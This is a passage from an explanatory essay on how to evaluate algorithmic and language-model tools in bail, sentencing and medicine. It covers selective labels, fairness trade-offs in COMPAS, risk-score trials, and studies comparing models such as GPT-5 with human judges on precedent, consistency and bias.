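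A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

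Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 70 of the patients with slow-growing tumors and 50 of those with fast-growing tumors survived for six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 30 of the fast-growing group do. Twenty more people have died, yet an administrator who looked only at the model's AUC would call the model a success, because the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70. It rose because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

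A model that helps patients can also look badly calibrated. If it gives patients a 30% chance of a heart attack and their doctors respond with a drug that works, fewer than 30% will have one. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. The way to find out whether a model helps is to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't.

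### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing a program with judges is hard because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. If a judge jails a man before his trial, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a program tries to predict.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But there were no repayment records for loans the officer had refused, so no one could check whether the program would have been right to approve them.

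We can't fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and criminal history. As Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the judge may have known something that isn't in the data. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 80, of whom police rearrest 16, and jails the other 20. A program recommends releasing all 100. If the jailed defendants are like the rest, releasing everyone would lead to 20 rearrests. But if the judge jailed those 20 because they had threatened witnesses, it might lead to as many as 36. From the records alone, we can tell only that the number would be between 16 and 36.

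Researchers can narrow the range by using the differences between judges. Where courts assign cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Researchers can take the people whom lenient judges released and let the program choose some of them to jail, until the total share jailed matches that of the strict judges. Everyone still free in this simulation really was released, so researchers can compare their recorded behavior with that of the people whom the strict judges released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses random assignment in a similar way to study bail.

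The method works only for defendants whom at least some judges release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. Even the most lenient judge can't release them, so there are no outcomes to observe. Newer statistical methods haven't removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming, in effect, that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing.

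A randomized trial can answer the third question more reliably. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on cash bail. Some of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well without it, and nobody can count them. But because assignment was random, the groups with and without the score contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well without bail, which is enough to measure the difference the score makes.

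Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without bail who go on to behave well. With it, the judge releases 720, and so imposes bail on about 20 fewer people who didn't need it, whatever the total number of such people. The actual trial found no significant improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well the score would do alone, because the judge hadn't released some of the people it would have released, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved.

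The same problem arises in intensive care, where doctors predict whether a comatose patient will recover before deciding whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. A program that learned from the hospital's records could conclude that such patients never recover. A car buyer likewise learns how the car she bought holds up, but not how the rejected ones would have, so she will probably never know if her agent wrongly ruled out the most reliable model.

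Recorded outcomes can be misleading too. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data usually show new arrests or convictions. Many crimes go unreported, and the number that police record depends partly on their resources. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates, which a court can count for itself.

### What the prediction leaves out

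Even complete records wouldn't make the comparison fair if the judge was trying to do more than predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan call it "omitted payoff bias" when a decision is wrongly judged by one outcome although the decision-maker also cared about others. Judges setting sentences care about desert, remorse and deterrence as well as reoffending. If a judge gives ten years to a man who committed a vicious assault and is unlikely to commit another, a program that scores sentences only by reoffending would count this one as a mistake. But the judge may have correctly predicted that the man was unlikely to reoffend and punished him for what he had done.

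This is why so much of the research is about bail. By law, judges deciding on release before trial are generally supposed to consider only whether the defendant will flee or endanger the public, which is close to what a risk score predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues still checked their program against other things judges might care about, including violent crime and the racial makeup of the jail population. No such list of checks would be enough for sentencing, because no later event reveals what punishment a robbery deserved. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts nevertheless use factual predictions of reoffending to reach normative judgments about sentences.

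In medicine, the omitted payoff is often something that matters to the patient. If a man with prostate cancer chose monitoring over surgery because he dreaded incontinence, a program that ranked treatments by survival alone would count his choice as an error, even though his doctor might think he had chosen well.

Shopping has a version of this problem, because companies can measure what customers do more easily than what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recommendation software that predicts clicks to identify preferences, although people often click mindlessly. A car agent that learned from clicks might keep offering sports cars to a mother of three who just likes looking at them. Judging an agent by the discount it wins has a similar flaw, because an agent that saved $1,500 on a car without automatic braking could get a better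 rating than one that paid full price for a safer car.

### Consistent or correct?

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers may compare a program with the average human decision instead. Whether this is a good test depends on how two kinds of error combine. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the distance between the average decision and the right one. Variance measures how widely the decisions scatter around their own average. If we square each decision's distance from the right answer and take the average, we get the mean squared error, and it always breaks down in the same way:

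mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose five judges read the same case and give sentences of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years, while a program always gives 6. The judges' average is 5. Their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, so their variance is 4. The program's squared distance is 1, so it is closer to the judges' average than the judges typically are.

The program may still be further from the right sentence than the judges are. If the right sentence is 3 years, the program is off by 3 years, so its squared error is 9. The judges' average is off by 2 years, so their mean squared error is 4 for bias plus 4 for variance, or 8.

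| Right sentence | Program's squared error | Judges' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 4 years | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 6 years | 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The program does better than the judges when the right sentence is more than three and a half years and worse when it is less. Anyone who argues that the program is more accurate therefore needs a reason to think the judges aren't much too harsh. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared language models with 123 retired judges, gives no such reason when it concludes that the models are closer to "any plausible ground truth" because they are close to the judges' average.

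Making decisions more consistent is still valuable. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of New York City's judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. If two men commit the same robbery and one gets two years while the other gets eight, they have a legitimate complaint, even if nobody can say which sentence was right.

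But judges can be consistent without a program. If the five judges sat together and imposed their average of 5 years, the variance would disappear. With a right sentence of 3 years, their squared error would be 4, compared with 9 for the program and 8 for judges sitting alone. Squared error treats a year too many as being as bad as a year too few, so anyone who thinks it worse to punish too much than too little would want a different measure.

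### What a clean record shows

Averages can hide rare disasters. A system that renews prescriptions might do well on almost every measure but, once in several hundred cases, renew a drug that puts someone in the hospital. A short trial could easily miss this. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made this point to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. Even if a complication hasn't happened in n patients, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n.

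This "rule of three" follows from a short calculation. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of no error in one case is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5% when np is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rule works well once there are more than about 30 cases.

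In one account of Utah's pilot, doctors check renewals for 250 patients in real time. If they found no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate could be zero, but at 1.2% the system would make about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 renewals without a serious error.

The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the ones in the trial. If the first 250 patients are mostly healthy people in their forties, the limit of 1.2% doesn't apply to a woman of 80 who takes nine drugs. After a major software update, the count should start again from zero. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the errors. If a wrongly renewed prescription slowly damages a patient's kidneys, a reviewer who looks at the case after a month will probably count it as error-free.

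## Do risk scores improve sentencing and bail decisions?

US courts have used risk scores for long enough that researchers can study both how well the scores predict and what happened to defendants. More of this research is about bail than sentencing. Most of the tools are simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tools usually rely on older statistical methods, and they could find only one court or parole system using advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board.

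### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight items from their criminal history. It doesn't use race or gender. Its makers appear to have estimated how much each fact raises the risk and rounded the results to whole numbers, so that anyone can add up the points. The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, a second score for the risk of missing court, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence. Dozens of US jurisdictions give the PSA to judges (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). New Mexico introduced it in 2017 and was still checking how well it worked when *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* appeared in December 2025.

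Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders agree on a table that turns each combination of scores into a recommendation to the judge, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). The same defendant could therefore get a recommendation of release in one county and of cash bail in the next.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. A defendant gets between 0 and 30 points for the risk of a new crime, and the software sorts the totals into six bands. It recommends jail for defendants in the top band and release for everyone else, in many cases with regular check-ins by phone or in person. At the cutoff for the top band, one more point changes the recommendation from release to jail. Where to put that cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with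 the cutoff for ovarian surgery.

COMPAS is harder to examine because Equivant, the company that sells it, publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it concluded that it also comes close to a weighted sum.

### How well the scores predict

One review of six bail tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another, of nine sentencing tools, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An AUC of 0.70 means a tool ranks a reoffender above someone who didn't reoffend about seven times in ten. The tools do somewhat better at predicting violent and sexual crimes, with average AUCs of 0.72 and 0.74 in an older analysis.

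More advanced methods might not help much. Machine learning works best with rich data such as images or long texts, but courts record only a few facts about each defendant. Angelova and colleagues found that the city's simple points system predicted nearly as well as a far more complex algorithm. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) built their own tool from Virginia's sentencing records. It could sort many defendants by risk, but even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

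### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black people as higher risk, but only about 23% of white people. The developer of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both claims were correct.

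The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS the same year, in *State v. Loomis*. A judge had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores before sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, but it barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges about the tool's limits.

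A small example shows how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
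| Share of reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe said of its scores. But a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. ProPublica objected to this kind of disparity in Northpointe's scores.

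This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Correctly flagged people then make up s × p of the group. For every v people flagged correctly, the tool flags 1 − v by mistake, so wrongly flagged people make up s × p × (1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

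false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If s and v are the same for two groups, only the last factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. As long as the tool flags some people by mistake, the false positive rates can match only if the groups reoffend at the same rate.

A court could instead insist on equal false positive rates. A tool might then flag 60% of reoffenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups. In group A it would flag 30 people correctly and 5 by mistake, so a flagged person would have an 86% chance of reoffending. In group B the chance would still be 60%. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two flagged people differently because of their group.

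A judge who sorts people into dangerous and harmless without software faces the same conflict. The arithmetic doesn't determine which kind of fairness a court should give up. That depends partly on why the groups' rates differ. If police watch group A more closely, some of the gap between 50 and 20 may reflect where officers patrol. A flag could then predict arrests equally well in both groups without predicting crimes equally well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most studies comparing racial groups check only whether a score means the same thing for each group. Those studies mostly find similar results across groups, but comparing false positive rates might have given a different result.

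### Simulations in which the algorithm decides

The best evidence that algorithms could improve bail decisions comes from New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of about 758,000 of the city's bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, then simulated using it to decide whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, the city could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have made these gains while reducing racial disparities.

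The judges did badly with the riskiest defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor crimes and too harsh with low-risk people accused of serious ones. A program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their usual habits without their lapses.

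Perhaps the judges knew something about the defendants that the records left out, or cared about something besides risk. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested this with the same records. It examined whether any extra information, combined with any of a range of priorities, could make the decisions of each of the 25 busiest judges consistent with accurate predictions. This was impossible for at least 20% of the judges, who reacted too little to differences in risk. But the test assumes that only certain recorded facts, such as age or the type of charge, affect how reluctant a judge is to jail someone. A judge who also hesitated to break up a family might fail the test even if their predictions were accurate.

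In these simulations, the algorithm's choice always takes effect. Real courts give judges a score and let them decide.

### Trials in which judges decide

In Dane County's randomized trial, seeing the PSA's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by less than six percentage points and didn't significantly improve their error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they hadn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the score influenced them.

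Following the score every time would probably have made things worse. In cases that judges decided without seeing the score, they imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time, while the score recommended it 36.5% of the time. Much of the extra bail would have been imposed on people who would have behaved well without it, especially people who weren't white. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

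Those results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report, which reached a similar conclusion. The score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the court released 58% without cash bail when it didn't see the score and 45% when it did. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

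A second trial, in Utah, had 9,855 cases and much stricter judges. They worked from written files, without a hearing, and in about half of all cases they imposed cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. Seeing the score raised the share of defendants they released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. Imai and colleagues say that whether this is an improvement depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime. Decisions made with the score looked better as they gave more weight to the harm of cash bail itself.

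Virginia's courts have used a risk score in sentencing since the early 2000s. When someone convicted of a nonviolent felony scores below a cutoff, the guidelines recommend an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a large difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be sentenced to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended one.

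Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the score's introduction, using offenders who weren't eligible for it as a control group. Sentences became shorter for low-risk people and longer for high-risk people, and these changes canceled out. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the right people. Over time the score seemed to influence judges less.

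### Which judges override well

A judge who rejects a recommendation may know something that the score leaves out, or may be wrong. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to jail.

A lenient judge will release more people who miss court or are arrested again, even if she is good at judging risk. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.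 When they overrode the algorithm, nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have by flipping a coin.

This seems to contradict Dane County, where the score did worse than the judges. Differences between the tools and places may explain part of this, but the comparisons also differ. Dane County's recommendations called for more cash bail than the judges wanted, which guaranteed extra bail for some harmless people. Comparing scores and judges at the same release rate removes that effect and tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk. A score can rank defendants better than most judges do and still give worse advice if the officials who write the recommendations set the cutoff badly.

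The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also too suspicious of people from out of state. After learning that a defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in unrelated cases, with no detectable benefit.

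The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the score would have to either find another way to pick them or train the others to use better information.

Judges who follow recommendations to release defendants may do little harm. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who often followed these recommendations released over three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, with no difference in reoffending. The two groups of judges may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the stricter judges were jailing many people without making the public safer.

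Recommendations may also affect decisions by changing who gets blamed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Many of the judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low score gives the judge some protection from blame. This might explain why sex offenders' sentences in Virginia became shorter on average, even though the guidelines let the score only lengthen the recommended sentences.

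### Who was right in Virginia?

The results of a more recent Virginia study seem favorable to the software. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, Yi-Jen Ho and other researchers examined over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. Recommending an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because their total also includes the high-risk people whose sentences got longer.

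Ho reports that when the software recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% if the judge chose jail. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending.

The figures don't establish this, because the judges chose who went into each group. Suppose 100 people have low scores, but 30 of them have just dropped out of drug treatment, which the score doesn't include. Those 30 have a 26% chance of reoffending whether or not they are jailed, and the other 70 have a 14% chance. If judges jail the 30 and give the others probation, the records will show a reoffending rate of 26% after jail and 14% after probation, even though jail made no difference. The judges would have correctly spotted people who were riskier than their scores indicated.

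The gap would show that the software was right only if jail nearly doubled a person's chance of reoffending. That is unlikely, because Stevenson and Doleac, using the cutoff again, found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending overall for up to seven years after the sentence. Their estimate applies to people near the cutoff and includes the time they were locked up, when they could hardly reoffend, so it doesn't rule out some harm from jail after release. Angelova and colleagues provide indirect evidence that judges pick riskier people to lock up. In the city they studied, defendants detained against the algorithm's advice had more previous arrests and convictions than those judges released. But most of those judges chose badly, so judges' selection of riskier people may not explain the whole gap in Virginia.

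Much of the gap most likely comes from judges jailing riskier people. But about three-quarters of the people they jailed against the recommendation didn't reoffend, so this doesn't justify every jail term. Some of the choices also look unfair. Ho found that when the software recommended an alternative to jail, judges refused it more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms were about a month longer on average than those of similar white offenders.

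### Predicting trouble and preventing it

A judge who follows an accurate score can improve outcomes only if the decision changes what defendants do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that cash bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of the people arrested in Dane County, who would behave well with it and badly without it. They also suspect that the PSA was poor at distinguishing between defendants, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Neither explanation is certain, but the first would limit how much any tool could help, however accurate it was.

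This also helps explain why the New York simulation looked so much better than the trials. The algorithm in the simulation chose who would be in jail, and people in jail can't skip court. Judges in Dane County chose who had to post bail, and some defendants paid it, were released, and could still miss their court dates.

Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of arrest if released, and bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% but leave the second man's at 40%. Both would get the same score, although bail would help only in the first case. Bail might even make a new crime more likely for a third man, who would lose his job while he tried to raise the money. A better tool would estimate what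 each defendant would do under each possible decision. That is much harder to learn from court records, because each defendant is subject to only one decision.

The most skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study relied less on cash bail than other judges and were much more likely to order drug treatment or counseling, possibly because these might address the cause of a defendant's behavior.

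### Why risk is only part of a just sentence

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because people tend to think a teenager is less to blame than an adult for the same act. A risk score can therefore give a judge a reason to sentence a 19-year-old more harshly than a 45-year-old for an identical theft, even though the 19-year-old's age is also a reason to be gentler.

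Judges in Virginia mostly favored leniency for young defendants over the risk score's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Counting this leniency as error would be another case of omitted payoff bias. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason, even in bail cases, where the law requires judges to consider only risk.

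In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received longer sentences. A more accurate score wouldn't settle whether that trade-off is good. It could sharpen the trade-off, since a tool that measured the effect of age more precisely might recommend even longer sentences for teenagers.

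One compromise would let a low score shorten a sentence but never let a high score lengthen it beyond what the crime deserves. This would protect the 19-year-old from extra punishment for crimes he hasn't committed. But the 45-year-old could still get probation partly because of his age while the 19-year-old went to jail for the same theft, even though many judges would consider the 19-year-old less to blame.

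## Can a language model set a just sentence?

A risk score at most estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A language model can read the whole case file and propose a sentence with reasons, so it could consider things the score leaves out, such as how badly a robber frightened the cashier, why he needed the money and whether he is sorry. Researchers have given several generations of language models the same cases as human judges and compared the results.

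A just sentence is consistent, lawful and deserved. It is consistent if the court would give the same sentence to anyone who did the same thing in the same circumstances. It is lawful if the court applied the right rules and stayed within the limits they set. It is deserved if it fits the seriousness of the crime and how much the offender is to blame. A sentence can meet some of these requirements but not others. If a statute allows up to ten years for theft and a court gives every shoplifter ten years, its sentences are consistent and lawful, but a teenager who took a pair of shoes doesn't deserve ten years.

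### Precedent and sympathy

The experiments that best test lawfulness involve legal decisions other than sentencing. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military commander of helping an allied army commit war crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically toward the crimes. Participants read either a precedent that required no such proof, under which the conviction should stand, or one that required it, under which the court should overturn the conviction.

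The commander also came in two versions. One regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while the other mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences have little to do with whether he committed the crime.

GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. It upheld the conviction significantly more often when the precedent supported it, and the commander's character made no significant difference. The students followed a similar pattern. The commander's character swayed the judges, but the precedent had no significant effect on them. The gap between GPT-4o and the judges was widest when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful commander. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, as did about nine in ten students but only about four in ten judges.

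Most of the newer models Posner and Saran tried also decided more like the students than the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, but Llama 4 Scout responded to the commander's character. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the hints about his character because they had to shorten the longest documents for it. This is unlikely, since the hints were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

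### Formalism, realism and who judged better

Legal scholars call GPT-4o's approach formalism, which means deciding by statutes and precedents alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences. Many realists think judges often should, because rules written in advance can lead to bad results. A formalist would say that GPT-4o decided the appeal better than the judges, but a realist might say the judges did better.

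Posner and Saran are inclined to side with the judges. They argue that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that few people would prefer students to professional judges. But students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at this part of it. The experiment doesn't show whether years on the bench teach judges to recognize when a rule is about to cause an injustice or only make them more confident about acting on sympathy.

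The judges didn't break any rule either, because the precedents were only persuasive, so a court could depart from them. Some of the pattern may also be chance, since there were only 31 judges. When the commander was remorseful, the judges upheld the conviction more often if the precedent favored overturning it, which neither formalism nor realism explains.

The same behavior could also be right in an appeal and wrong at sentencing. Remorse doesn't change whether the commander committed the crime, but many judges think it bears on how severe his punishment should be. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too. GPT-4o mentioned the commander's work for reconciliation, then dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction every time and gave moral and practical reasons for the rule it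 was applying. If a model set sentences, facts like remorse would have to be able to change the result.

### Rules, standards and a cap on damages

A war crimes appeal is unusual, so Posner and Saran also tested an ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 federal judges. The victim had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. The judges had to choose between Nebraska law, under which she could recover the full amount, and Kansas law, which then capped such damages at $250,000.

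Judges assigned to a Wyoming court had to follow a rule, which was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those assigned to South Dakota had a standard, which is less definite than a rule. They had to apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 of its runs, while the judges did so about half the time. The other models varied widely.

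| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' figure probably understates how well judges apply the law. Those tested had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard had only one right answer, in which case some of the judges' errors were legitimate decisions. But some judges broke Wyoming's rule even though it was clear.

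Many of the judges who departed from the law may have done so on purpose. The judges applied the cap on compensation in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the flexible standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran think some judges found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. GPT-5 always applied the cap when the law required it.

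The nearest equivalent in criminal law is a mandatory minimum, the shortest sentence a judge may impose. Suppose the minimum for carrying a certain amount of drugs is ten years, and a courier carried that amount because a gang had threatened her daughter. A judge who thought ten years far too long might search for a lawful exception. A model that behaved as GPT-5 did in the accident case might impose the ten years without looking for one. This would please people who worry about judges making up the law, but not those who want a judge to protect the courier from a badly drafted statute.

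Much of US sentencing law is closer to South Dakota's standard than to Wyoming's rule. Federal law, for example, requires a sentence to be sufficient but no greater than necessary, which gives researchers no single correct answer to score a model against. GPT-5's perfect record is strong evidence that a language model can apply a clear rule to a long file, but little evidence of how the model would choose between three years and eight when the law allows both.

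### Less variation between judges

Consistency is easier to measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a University of Haifa study, 123 retired judges and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families sentenced the offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Using a model could therefore make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge hears the case.

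Consistency requires more than similar answers to the same text. A model could give a man six years every time and still give a woman four for the same assault. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as jurors in sexual assault cases, showed less random variation than people and were less likely to convict, but mirrored people's psychological biases.

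Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested for such biases by taking 1,100 Chinese court documents and changing one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. None of these facts should affect the sentence. They left out cases where the changed fact could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery case. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

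Hu and colleagues found bias across the models, strongest for demographic facts. Larger and more recent models were not significantly fairer. The newest models did best in the accident case, but that case had one correct answer, and a model that gave it could not also give a biased one. A Chinese judge can usually choose a prison term from a wide range, so prejudice can change the sentence by months without the judge breaking any rule.

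More accurate predictions of the real courts' sentences also tended to be more biased. This may be because a model that closely imitates courts copies their prejudices along with their good judgment. If so, training a model to match past sentences more closely could make it less fair.

### Victims, doctors and the order of the evidence

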